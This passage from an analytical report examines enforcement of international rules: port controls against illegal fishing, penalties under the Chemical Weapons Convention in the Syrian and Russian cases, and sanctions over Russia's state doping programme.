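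Only 61% of respondents sent inspection results to the flag state, although the treaty requires this after every inspection. FAO's *Report of the Fifth Meeting of the Parties* (2026) records that the parties consider information exchange central to the agreement. FAO has built an online system for exchanging this information and keeps a global register of fishing and support vessels. A 2025 FAO evaluation found that the countries taking part in the register accounted for half of the eligible fleet.

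### China joins

China became the 82nd party to the treaty on 16 April 2025, according to Dialogue Earth's *China joins major treaty to curb illegal fishing*. FAO reported that the treaty had 86 parties by September 2026. Because the European Union counts as one party, the 86 represent 110 FAO members. Nearly three-quarters of coastal states now belong.

China's accession matters because it has a large fleet and is the world's largest producer and consumer of seafood. Of the 972 industrial and semi-industrial vessels that one non-profit listed for illegal fishing between 2010 and 2022, a third flew the Chinese flag. Other parties could already inspect Chinese ships in their ports, because the treaty covers any foreign vessel. By joining, China agreed to make its ships cooperate with inspectors and to investigate when a foreign port reports clear grounds for suspicion.

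China must also control its own ports. By June 2026 it had designated a first group of 23 ports and begun inspecting foreign ships, as Chen (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua. The effect on landings in China may be modest at first, since Chinese ships make over 99% of the visits to its ten busiest fishing ports.

Unlike the ozone treaty, the agreement does not ban trade with countries that stay outside it. A lax port may gain business when its neighbours tighten their controls, because ships carrying illegal catch have fewer other places to land it. Help with the cost of inspections gives poorer states one reason to join. FAO's programme ran 22 projects in over 50 countries between 2017 and 2024 with almost $28 million from donors. FAO's evaluators warn that this support will end if the donations stop.

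### Longer trips to an open port

In September 2025 Elizabeth Selig and colleagues published a study in *Science Advances* on how fishing fleets had responded to the treaty. According to Stanford University's *More scrutiny of domestic fleets could help deter illegal fishing* (2025), the researchers used satellite tracking data to compare the five years before the treaty took effect with the five years after. They examined vessels of more than 300 gross tons, which make up most of the fleet on the high seas. Since they could not weigh the catches, they estimated them from each vessel's engine power and the hours it spent fishing.

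| Measure | Before or at the start | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to a port outside the treaty | 2016 level | nearly double |
| Share of estimated catch landed in member countries | 2016 level | double |
| Share of estimated catch landed in the vessel's own flag state | 31% (2016) | 46% |
| Share of port visits by vessels in their own flag state | 45% (2015) | 66% |

The longer distance reduces the profit from illegal fishing. Suppose the nearest open port is now 1,000 nautical miles away instead of 500. A ship that travels at 10 knots needs 50 more hours each way, or about four extra days per round trip. At $6,000 a day to run the ship, the detour costs $25,000. A voyage that used to bring in $100,000 more than legal fishing now brings in only $75,000 more. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter the voyage falls from $1 million to $750,000, without any improvement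 in policing.

Some of these changes would have happened even if every ship had kept using the same ports. Suppose ten ports each receive a tenth of the catch, and three of them are in member countries. If the countries of three more ports join, the members' share doubles even though no ship has changed ports. The distance to a non-member port also grows as countries join, regardless of what ships do. The study therefore shows that avoiding the treaty has become more expensive. It does not measure illegal fishing, and the ships most likely to break the rules are also the most likely to switch off their beacons.

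The last two rows of the table point to a loophole. The treaty's inspection rules cover foreign ships. Article 20 requires a country's controls on its own ships to be as effective as those rules, but not identical to them, and many countries check their own fleets less.

An owner can use this gap in three ways. The owner can switch the ship to the flag of the country where it will land its catch. The fishing vessel and the refrigerated cargo ship that takes its catch can both fly the landing country's flag, so that no foreign ship lands the fish. The owner can also use a ship from a member's overseas territories, which that member may treat as its own. After the treaty took effect, visits to member ports by vessels that had changed flags rose by 30% compared with 2010–2015. The study did not establish how many of those owners were trying to avoid inspection.

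More landings by domestic ships are not in themselves a bad sign, since a flag state has full authority over its own ships and may find it easier to hold a local owner to account than a foreign one. The danger is that a government inspects foreign ships carefully and leaves its own fleet alone, perhaps because local owners have political influence.

### Ports of convenience

A port where vessels can land fish under weak controls is sometimes called a port of convenience, by analogy with the flags of convenience that let them fish under weak controls. Le Billon and colleagues report that illegal fishing vessels are more likely to dock at free ports and in countries with high corruption and ineffective catch inspections.

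The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Port State Measures Agreement Implementation Improves* (2026) describes a series of studies that scored countries' ports from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk). Internal risk includes a country's corruption and its record in regional organisations. External risk covers the ships that visit, including blacklisted ones and those flying flags of convenience.

| Average score | 2017 | 2020 | 2023 |
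|---|---|---|---|
| Internal risk | 2.30 | 2.23 | 2.12 |
| External risk | 2.48 | 2.52 | 2.40 |
| Overall risk | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.25 |

Overall risk fell by 6%, and treaty members had lower risk scores than non-members. The Pew Charitable Trusts suggest that membership alone may deter illegal fishing. But membership is one of the indicators in the score, so joining lowers a country's score by definition. External risk is a better guide to what ships do, and it fell by only 3%.

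High-risk vessels still tended to visit countries with weak rules or weak enforcement. Asia had the highest overall risk in 2023, followed by the Near East. An earlier brief, The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Despite progress illegal catch continues to reach the market* (2023), found more high-risk vessels heading for ports with no such controls. The ozone negotiators feared the same kind of leakage from factories relocating.

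Foreign ships made under 3% of the roughly 2.1 million port visits that the researchers identified in 2023. The share is far smaller than in Selig's study because Pew's figures include coastal boats. Counting visits also understates the importance of foreign ships, since one refrigerated cargo ship can carry as much fish as hundreds of small boats. Even so, a treaty that governments apply mainly to foreign ships leaves most landings to ordinary national controls, which vary widely.

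The data are improving but still contain errors. In 2023 the researchers could map about 75% of fishing voyages, up from 50% in 2017. The 75% is a share of detected voyages only, so it does not contradict the radar survey. One ship appeared to visit Dubai 677 times in a year, which the analysts doubted but could not disprove.

### Catch documents, import bans and warning cards

Governments can also close their markets to illegally caught fish, which affects owners who have found an open port. An early test was Patagonian toothfish, an expensive deep-water species often sold as Chilean sea bass. In the late 1990s, illegal operators in the Southern Ocean earned so much from the fish that they abandoned ships when caught and bought new ones.

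In 2000 the commission that manages Antarctic fisheries introduced a catch document for toothfish. The flag state certifies where and when the ship caught the fish, port officials confirm the landed weight, and the document travels with the shipment. Member countries refuse imports without it. Some shipowners responded by claiming to have fished just outside the regulated waters, in quantities that scientists found implausible. Estimates of illegal catches nevertheless fell steeply over the following decade, though not because of the documents alone. Australia and France were also patrolling the area and seizing ships.

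The commission for Atlantic tuna put pressure on flag states directly. In 1996 it told its members to ban imports of bluefin tuna from Belize, Honduras and Panama, whose ships were undermining its limits. Panama joined the commission and tightened its controls, and the members lifted its ban in 1999. But owners could still register their ships in other countries, and some ships moved to registers that the commission had not yet targeted. The members then had to identify each new flag and agree on another ban.

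The European Union has combined the two approaches since 2010. Imports of wild-caught sea fish need a certificate from the flag state, and the EU gives a yellow card to a country that does too little against illegal fishing. If the country does not improve, the EU issues a red card and bans fish caught by that country's ships. Thailand, a major seafood exporter, received a yellow card in 2015. It rewrote its fisheries law and expanded its monitoring of ships, and the EU withdrew the card in 2019. Belize lost access to the EU market in March 2014 and regained it that December after reforms.

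These cases show that governments will change their laws to keep a valuable market. They are weaker evidence that less illegal fish comes ashore. In 2007, before the certificates, an estimated $1.5 billion of the EU's $23.5 billion in seafood imports was linked to illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing, but no comparable later figure shows whether the share has fallen. Exporters can also send fish of doubtful origin to countries that require fewer documents. China imported $22.5 billion of seafood, according to Le Billon and colleagues, and nobody has estimated how much of it was illegal.

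Le Billon and colleagues also object that trade measures fall mostly on developing countries. Large companies can afford the paperwork, or can falsify it more convincingly, while small exporters may lose their customers. Still, FAO's evaluators expect market pressure such as the EU's cards to be a key reason countries maintain their port controls.

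## Punishing states that use chemical weapons

No single authority can punish a government for using poison gas the way port officials can turn away a suspect fishing vessel. Investigators first have to establish that someone used a chemical weapon (detection), then somebody has to name the culprit (attribution), and then other governments have to agree on a penalty. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have completed all three steps against only one state, Syria. It took them four years, and the penalty did not change the Syrian government's behaviour. In the cases against Russia, the OPCW has confirmed the identity of the chemical several times but has never named a perpetrator.

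### Penalties under the Convention

Under the steps Trapp describes, the Executive Council can first give a state that has broken the rules a deadline to correct the violation. If the state misses it, the Conference, in which every member has a vote, can suspend some of the state's rights. For breaches that seriously damage the treaty's aims, the Conference can recommend collective measures. Either body can also refer a grave case to the UN Security Council, which alone can authorise force.

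The Convention is vague about who decides that a state has broken it. Some negotiators wanted each government to judge for itself, while others expected the Executive Council to decide. The voting rules suggest that the Council can decide, since it needs only a two-thirds majority. The Conference tries for consensus first and can then decide by two-thirds of those voting. In the Security Council, by contrast, any of the five permanent members, including Russia, can veto a decision.

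The probabilities of the steps multiply, as in the deterrence condition. Suppose investigators confirm 90% of attacks, somebody credibly names the attacker in half of those cases, and governments impose a serious penalty on a fifth of the named attackers. An attacker then has a 9% chance of a serious penalty. Confirming every attack would raise that only to 10%, but doubling the chance of a penalty after attribution would raise it to 18%.

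### Syria gives up part of its arsenal

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. UN investigators confirmed the use of sarin within a month, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets. The United States threatened airstrikes, and Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that Syria joined the OPCW to avoid them, under pressure from Washington and Moscow. The Security Council then ordered Syria to disarm and resolved to impose measures if it did not comply.

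Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped ship them out and destroy them. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that everything removed in 2014 and all 27 declared production facilities were destroyed. The threat of force therefore achieved a great deal in a country at war.

But the declaration was incomplete. OPCW staff have reported 26 problems with it since 2014, some involving large quantities of possible undeclared weapons, and Syria has resolved only seven. The government also kept using gas, including chlorine, which a state can lawfully keep for purifying water.

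### Who may name the attacker

In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, set up a joint UN–OPCW investigation to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The investigators blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. They blamed the militant group Islamic State for two mustard gas attacks.

Russia, Syria's ally, used its veto to block both punishment and further attribution. In February 2017 it joined China in vetoing sanctions based on the investigation's first findings, and that autumn it vetoed the renewal of the investigation. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun. They had instead relied on samples, witnesses and images obtained elsewhere, partly because the area was dangerous, but ending the investigation did not improve the evidence.

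Other governments then moved attribution to the OPCW, where Russia has no veto. In June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have OPCW staff identify perpetrators in Syria. Opponents argued that only the Security Council could grant that power. A year later, Trapp described a growing controversy over whether these investigations were wise or even legal.

The new team names a perpetrator if it finds "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than criminal courts use. Its first report, in April 2020, concerned three attacks on the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017. It found that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and had hit a hospital with chlorine. The Syrian rights group SNHR considers the report important because it identified both the chemicals used in specific attacks and the military force behind them.

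The team has now attributed six incidents to government forces and one to Islamic State. Its latest report, from January 2026, concludes that a helicopter under the control of an elite Syrian unit dropped a chlorine cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. The report came more than nine years after the attack, when the government responsible had already fallen.

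### The loss of voting rights

In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Al-Lataminah attacks, declare its remaining weapons and resolve the problems with its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organisation. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, no member had faced such a sanction before.

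Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension largely symbolic, though it signaled that members would not accept the breach. Syria lost one vote among 193 but remained bound by its obligations, and the suspension did not bar other members from trading with it. A government fighting for survival was unlikely to give up a useful weapon to recover that vote. When rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, Syria had still not met any of the 2020 demands.

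Some governments also punished Syria by force, without Security Council approval. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base after the Khan Shaykhun attack. A year later, after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France struck three sites. The first strike did not end the attacks. Reports of chemical attacks became rare after the second, but by then the government had recaptured much of the country and had less need for gas. The available evidence does not show whether the second strike or this reduced need explains the decline.

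### What inspectors found after Assad

The OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) refers to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by Assad's government. After it fell, the new authorities let inspectors visit suspected sites, interview people who had worked on the programme and copy tens of thousands of pages of documents. Syria had declared 26 locations. The OPCW now thinks that over 100 others may have been involved in the programme, and by May 2026 it had visited more than 20.

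That month inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites in the north and centre of the country. Some of the rockets are the same type as those used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). These rockets add to the case against Assad's forces 13 years after the attack, though they do not prove who carried it out.

Access has not solved every problem. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that former weapons experts had told them about. The cylinders were gone, although the inspectors had asked the authorities to keep them in place. Syrian officials said someone had removed them in December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. Inspectors saw parts at the scrapyard that might have come from the cylinders. Syria opened an investigation.

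Syria has begun destroying the newly found weapons. OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August 2026 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026), the first weapons Syria had destroyed since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), an article for Syria's state news agency, reports that Syria destroyed a first chemical missile in November.

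Members restored Syria's rights before it had met the conditions for getting them back. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete everything the Council had demanded in 2020, and in May 2026 the OPCW still counted none of it as complete. But the Conference had already let the Council decide on the basis of "any progress made". The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) adds that this sets no precedent. The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) lists the steps the Council welcomed, including an amended declaration. Continuing to penalize a cooperative government for its predecessor's conduct would have served little purpose, but a future violator may expect to bargain over its own conditions.

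### The poisonings of Skripal and Navalny

In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified a novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. The OPCW tested its own samples and confirmed the result, but did not say where the poison came from. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection to them, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent.

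Britain itself attributed the attack to Russia. Police charged men whom the government identified as Russian military intelligence officers, and a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the operation. Russia has always denied involvement.

The penalties were national too. Britain and more than 20 other countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats. The United States restricted exports and loans to Russia, and the European Union created a sanctions list for people involved with chemical weapons. These penalties did not prevent the next case, in August 2020, when the opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight over Siberia. After doctors moved him to Berlin, a German military laboratory found a novichok-type agent, and the OPCW confirmed the finding at Germany's request. European governments imposed sanctions on Russian officials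 and a state research institute.

In October 2021, 45 members used the Convention's clarification procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning. Russia replied with questions of its own. The treaty process stopped there, because the OPCW had no mandate to say who was responsible.

Navalny recovered, returned to Russia and died in prison there in February 2024. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain concluded from samples taken from his remains that he had been poisoned with epibatidine. As of March 2026 the OPCW had not confirmed this and was leaving the matter to member states. If the five countries are right, the Russian state is the obvious suspect because Navalny died in its custody, but that also makes an independent investigation at the scene almost impossible.

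### Tear gas in Ukraine

OPCW experts have visited Ukraine three times at its request, and they found the tear gas CS in several samples from the battlefield. CS seldom kills by itself, but it can drive soldiers out of a trench and into gunfire. The experts did not establish who had released it. In May 2024, the United States accused Russia of using both tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and imposed sanctions. Britain imposed its own later that year. Russia was already under such heavy sanctions for the invasion that a few more probably made little difference.

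Russia makes the same accusation against Ukraine. Its ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, alleged that Ukrainian forces had used chloropicrin in January and April 2026, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. An independent finding would help governments that do not want to take either side's word, but the 2018 decision created an attribution team only for Syria. In March 2026, the OPCW's head told members that they would have to approve any similar arrangement elsewhere case by case.

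Members have shown their disapproval by keeping Russia off the Executive Council. In November 2026 it failed to win a seat for the fourth time in a row. The Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform, citing Ukraine's foreign minister, reported 117 votes for Poland, 111 for Estonia and 46 for Russia. Vesti reported that after the vote Tarabrin complained to the Conference that a politically united bloc now held more than a third of the Council's seats. A bloc that size can block a decision, since 14 of the 41 members can prevent a two-thirds majority, but it would need many more votes to pass one.

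Russia can still vote in the Conference, and losing an election is not a penalty under the treaty. There might be enough votes to suspend Russia. If the 46 governments that voted for it also opposed its suspension, 92 votes would be enough to pass the measure, five more than the number that voted to suspend Syria. This is a rough guide, because a government can back another candidate for a seat and still be unwilling to punish a nuclear power. Some may also fear that Russia would leave the Convention and end inspections on its territory.

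| Case | Who identified the chemical | How far the treaty or UN process went |
|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, 2013 | UN investigators | stalled at attribution, though Syria disarmed in part under threat |
| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | OPCW | attribution, then a veto ended the investigation |
| Al-Lataminah, 2017 | OPCW | punishment after four years, with little effect |
| Salisbury, 2018 | Britain and OPCW | stalled at attribution |
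| Navalny, 2020 | Germany and OPCW | stalled at attribution |
| Navalny, 2024 | five European governments | no OPCW confirmation as of March 2026 |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | OPCW (tear gas only) | stalled at attribution |

### Has the norm eroded?

The case for erosion rests on events since 2013. Syria joined the Convention, kept part of its arsenal and gassed its own citizens for years. Investigators said these attacks killed or injured thousands, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, first protected Syria and is now accused of using chemical weapons itself. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) expresses great concern at the growing number of allegations worldwide. Allegations alone don't establish use, and warring sides have reasons to invent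 them, but laboratory results from Ukraine support at least the presence of a banned means of warfare.

On the other reading, the rule is holding, since few of the 193 members break it. China's Position Paper on Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW (2025) still calls the OPCW one of the most universal and effective international organisations, even though China voted against the 2018 attribution decision. Accused governments deny using chemical weapons rather than claim a right to them. Reactions have also grown stronger since the 1980s, when Iraq used gas against Iran for years and no outside power threatened to attack it in response.

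The figure of 193 members overstates the Convention's success, however, because most of them never had chemical weapons and may never have wanted them. Eight members declared stockpiles and so had the most to give up. The OPCW has accused one of them, Syria, of serious violations, and national governments have accused another, Russia. The other six, including the United States, appear to have kept to the ban since destroying their weapons, though no treaty penalty could have hurt the United States much.

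The evidence is consistent with a norm against chemical weapons that most states still follow but cannot enforce against a determined violator with a powerful protector. It does not show that the others comply because they fear punishment. Gas is of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits, so a well-equipped army gives up little by renouncing it. Assad's forces used it mostly on towns and rebel areas where people had no such protection.

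## Punishing Russia for state-sponsored doping

Russia can veto Security Council action against itself but not decisions about who competes at the Olympics, so sports bodies could punish it for the doping programme its officials ran from at least 2011 to 2015. The best-known penalty took away Russia's flag and anthem for two years but let most of its athletes compete. A much longer exclusion from athletics put more pressure on Russian officials. Investigators also used the Moscow laboratory's records to bring cases against individual athletes.

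### How the laboratory hid positive tests

The Moscow laboratory was the only one in Russia accredited by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) to analyse athletes' samples. In *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), the Court of Arbitration for Sport draws on an investigation by the Canadian law professor Richard McLaren to describe how the laboratory protected dopers. Staff first screened each sample in the normal way. If one looked positive, a go-between took the bottle number to RUSADA and learned the athlete's name. The deputy sports minister then ordered the laboratory either to "save" the athlete or to "quarantine" the sample. After a "save" order, the laboratory reported the sample as clean.

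False reports were riskier at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, where foreign experts worked in the laboratory. McLaren found that staff there swapped the samples instead. Officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, opened bottles that the manufacturer considered tamper-proof. Staff passed the samples through a hole in the wall at night and replaced the contents with clean urine the athletes had provided months earlier. Officials later swapped the urine in Moscow's stored samples too, so that retests would not expose the false reports.

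Testers had almost no chance of catching a protected athlete, however many samples they collected. Retesting stored samples has exposed many Olympic medallists years later, but it offered little protection against a state that could open the bottles.

### Whistleblowers and journalists

Whistleblowers, rather than ordinary testing, exposed the programme. Vitaly Stepanov, a former RUSADA employee, and his wife Yuliya Stepanova, an 800-metre runner who had herself doped, took their evidence to the German journalist Hajo Seppelt. Stepanova had secretly recorded coaches and athletes. German television broadcast their story in December 2014, more than four years after Stepanov first approached WADA.

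WADA then appointed a commission under its former president Richard Pound. In November 2015 the commission confirmed widespread cheating in Russian athletics. WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant with the World Anti-Doping Code and suspended the Moscow laboratory's accreditation. The laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, left for the United States and described the Sochi swaps to *The New York Times* in May 2016.

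McLaren investigated these claims for WADA. In July 2016 he reported that the sports ministry had directed the manipulation with the help of the FSB and both laboratories. In a second report that December, he concluded that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had taken part in the cover-up or benefited from it. The evidence against some of them was too weak for a disciplinary case, so the figure is not a count of proven dopers.

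The whistleblowers suffered for coming forward. Stepanov and Stepanova left Russia, and Rodchenkov went into hiding. When Stepanova asked to compete as a neutral at the 2016 Olympics in Rio de Janeiro, the International Olympic Committee (IOC) refused, partly because of her own doping record. Other insiders could reasonably have concluded that they would gain little by speaking up.

### Rio and Pyeongchang

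The first McLaren report came out less than three weeks before the Rio Games. The IOC declined to ban the whole Russian team and let each sport's federation decide which Russians could compete. About 280 of the 389 athletes on Russia's list competed. The athletics federation admitted only the long jumper Darya Klishina, who had trained and taken her drug tests in the United States. The weightlifting federation excluded every Russian, and the International Paralympic Committee banned the entire Russian team from the Paralympics.

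In December 2017 the IOC suspended the Russian Olympic Committee. The IOC still let 168 Russians compete at the 2018 Winter Games in Pyeongchang, South Korea, as "Olympic Athletes from Russia", under the Olympic flag. It lifted the suspension three days after the Games ended.

The IOC also tried individual cases and disqualified 43 Russians from the Sochi results. In February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 of them because the IOC had too little evidence to prove that they took part in the doping scheme. The court did not find that the scheme never existed.

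WADA was poorly equipped to punish a national agency at this point. According to the International Paralympic Committee's *WADA Foundation Board take decisive action for clean sport*, WADA's board approved the development of graded penalties for non-compliance only after the scandal had broken. WADA could not use the new rules to punish Russia for the doping programme itself, because they took effect on 1 April 2018 and covered only later conduct.

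### The altered laboratory data

WADA needed the Moscow laboratory's records to prosecute athletes whose positive tests had disappeared. Russian authorities refused access for years, saying they had sealed the records for a criminal investigation. In September 2018 WADA reinstated RUSADA on condition that it deliver authentic data for 2011–2015.

WADA's staff copied the laboratory's data in January 2019 and could check it against a copy of the database that a whistleblower had given them in 2017. According to a legal note by WADA (2021), its investigators concluded that somebody had deleted and altered records since November 2018, some of them while WADA's staff were copying the data. Somebody had also planted messages to make the cover-up look like a private scheme by Rodchenkov to extort money from athletes.

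In December 2019 WADA proposed four years of penalties. Russia could not fly its flag at major events or host them, and its officials could not attend. Russian athletes could compete only as neutrals, and only if they showed they were not implicated. RUSADA would pay a fine of up to $100,000, a trivial amount for a state that had reportedly spent about $50 billion on the Sochi Games.

### The award of December 2020

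RUSADA disputed the penalties, and the case went to three arbitrators at the Court of Arbitration for Sport. RUSADA argued that routine operations and system faults explained the changes to the data. It also argued that even if somebody had altered the data deliberately, it could not be held responsible for unknown people in a laboratory it did not control.

The panel rejected both arguments. It had no doubt that the manipulation was deliberate, and it noted that the laboratory was then a supposed crime scene controlled by a police agency that reported to Russia's president. It also held that the rules make a national anti-doping agency strictly liable for failing to deliver the data. Otherwise a government could sabotage the system through another body, and the agency would escape any penalty by pleading innocence.

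The panel agreed that the breach "could hardly be more serious" and that sport needed strong action to deter a repeat. Yet it halved the penalty and weakened several other parts of the package.

| | WADA's proposal | The panel's award |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | four years | two years, to December 2022 |
| Events | Olympics, Paralympics, world championships, Youth Olympics and other major multi-sport events | Olympics, Paralympics and world championships |
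| Athletes | neutrals who could show they were not implicated | neutrals, without that extra test |
| Government officials | barred | barred unless the host country's leaders invited them |
| Senior officials of the Russian Olympic Committee | barred | free to attend |

The panel relied on proportionality, the principle that a penalty must be capable of achieving its aim, be necessary for it, and not burden people more than the aim justifies. It considered milder consequences sufficient, but WADA complained that the award did not fully explain why. In announcing the decision, the court also mentioned the need to encourage the next generation of Russian athletes to take part in clean international sport.

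A four-year penalty would have covered the 2024 Games in Paris. The shorter one covered Tokyo in 2021 and Beijing in 2022, where the Russians competed as ROC (Russian Olympic Committee) in uniforms that could carry the national colours. They won 71 medals in Tokyo, compared with 56 in Rio. If the government wanted medals, the shorter penalty barely reduced the gain from cheating, although Russia did lose some prestige.

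### Should clean athletes pay?

Excluding a whole team punishes athletes who never doped, but requiring proof against each athlete favours a state that destroys evidence. Suppose a country sends 100 athletes, 20 of whom dope, and the surviving records prove only five cases. These invented figures show the choice:

| Rule | Dopers excluded | Clean athletes excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude only proven dopers | 5 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
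| Exclude everyone | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 |
| Admit only athletes with enough tests abroad | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 |

Supporters of tougher collective sanctions argue that clean rivals lose medals if the rule is too lenient. Travis Tygart, head of the US Anti-Doping Agency, called the 2020 award a "weak, watered-down outcome" in an agency statement. A government that dopes athletes for national prestige may also care little about bans on a few of them as long as the team keeps competing.

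The Russian side called the package illegal collective punishment. It argued that WADA had not identified the people who altered the data or explained how penalties on innocent athletes would reduce doping. Athletes who joined the case objected that they would have to prove their innocence. Stanislav Pozdnyakov, then president of the Russian Olympic Committee, considered the most important result to be the panel's refusal to impose collective responsibility.

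The panel held that restrictions on athletes are consequences of their national agency's failure, not sanctions against the athletes, because the restrictions do not respond to anything the athletes did. This distinction may satisfy the law, but a clean athlete who misses the Olympics suffers the same loss either way.

Collective penalties work best if the people who bear them can influence the government. South Korean electronics exporters had a strong interest in their country joining the ozone treaty. Some Russian athletes spoke out. The high jumper Mariya Lasitskene, who competed as a neutral, blamed Russian sports officials for the continuing exclusion. But athletes have little power over a sports ministry and even less over the FSB.

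The case for shifting the burden of proof to athletes is strongest where a state has tampered with the evidence, because otherwise the state benefits from the tampering. Admitting only athletes with a reliable record of tests abroad still excludes some clean athletes, but it gives other clean athletes a way to return to competition that their government cannot easily corrupt.

### Athletics sets conditions for return

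World Athletics, the sport's governing body, followed roughly this approach. It suspended Russia's athletics federation in November 2015 and later let individual Russians apply to compete as neutrals if they met its anti-doping criteria. The suspension had no set end date. To be reinstated, the federation had to satisfy a taskforce that it had changed its leadership and practices.

In 2019, investigators charged senior officials of the Russian athletics federation over forged documents meant to excuse a high jumper's missed tests, and World Athletics halted the reinstatement process and the neutral programme. It then fined the federation $10 million, 100 times the maximum fine in WADA's package, but suspended half of it. When the federation missed the payment deadline in 2020, World Athletics threatened to expel it, and the sports ministry paid.

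The Russian federation accepted a detailed recovery plan with outside experts to monitor it. World Athletics resumed the neutral programme but capped the Russian entry for the Tokyo Olympics at ten athletes. It lifted the doping suspension in March 2023, after more than seven years.

Officials paid money and accepted supervision to get their athletes back into competition, which is better evidence of pressure than anything that followed the court's 2020 award. The penalties in that award expired after two years whether or not anybody reformed. However, no survey shows how much doping in Russian athletics fell.

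### Cases built on the recovered data

Despite the deletions, evidence from the Moscow records had led to more than 220 individual sanctions by 2023, according to eNCA's *WADA sends Russian anti-doping agency case to arbitration*. That is about one for every five athletes in McLaren's total, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same people.

The cases take a long time. In November 2026 the International Testing Agency, which runs anti-doping programmes for sports federations, announced rulings against four Russian rowers in *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers*. Their samples from June and July 2014 had contained three steroids. The agency notified them in April 2021, and the anti-doping division of the Court of Arbitration for Sport decided the case five years later, in April 2026.

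All four rowers forfeited their medals, points and prizes from mid-2014 to the end of 2015. Three also received bans of two years and three months, but these were backdated to April 2021 and so had expired in July 2023, before they were imposed. These rulings can correct the record, but a ban announced after it has expired does little to deter others.

### Doping penalties and exclusions over Ukraine

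Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to separate exclusions. World Athletics banned all Russian athletes that March, a year before it lifted the doping suspension. The Associated Press's *Russian track and field files new claim with CAS over sanctions* (2026) reports that World Athletics kept this ban in July 2026, even though the IOC had eased its own restrictions and recommended that other sports do the same.

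| Measure | Reason | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World Athletics' suspension of the Russian federation, 2015 | doping | lifted in March 2023 |
| Flag and hosting penalties, 2020 | altered laboratory data | expired in December 2022 |
| World Athletics' exclusion of Russian athletes, 2022 | invasion of Ukraine | in force, with two Russian claims pending |
| IOC's suspension of the Russian Olympic Committee, 2023 | its takeover of sports bodies in occupied Ukraine | provisionally lifted in July 2026, with a Ukrainian appeal pending |
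| Ice hockey's exclusion of Russian teams | safety and security after the invasion | overturned in October 2026 |
| Curling's exclusion of Russian adults | refusals to play or host, visa problems | upheld until the end of 2026 |

The ice hockey case concerned security, not doping. In a media release of 30 October, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2026) announced that the sport's federation must admit Russian teams to five tournaments, starting with the world junior championship in Canada on 26 December. The arbitrators unanimously found too little evidence for the federation's security concerns. Two weeks earlier, another panel had let the curling federation keep Russian adults out because it accepted that their return would disrupt competitions. The luge and skiing federations had to readmit Russians, but only as individual neutrals who meet strict criteria.

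According to *Russia wants to return to international competition* (Mann, 2026), Russia is seeking a full return to competition this winter, while a small group of countries resists. The doping penalties are hard to judge after early 2022 because they overlapped with Russia's exclusion over the war. For example, a Russian runner who missed the 2024 Olympics was excluded because of the war, since the doping suspension had already ended.

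### RUSADA's status

*Who Checks Russia's Skiers?* (Teige, 2026) cites a WADA update of 6 November 2026 confirming that Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, remains non-compliant, and notes that Russian skiers are returning to international competition anyway. The agency's non-compliant status now does less to keep athletes out than the penalties once attached to it did.

One obstacle was Russian sports law. After an audit in September 2022, WADA alleged that the law conflicted with the Code. RUSADA disputed this, and the case went to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in 2023. In June 2026 President Putin signed amendments that require Russia to fight doping in line with the Code, as Balakirev reported for the state broadcaster Vesti.

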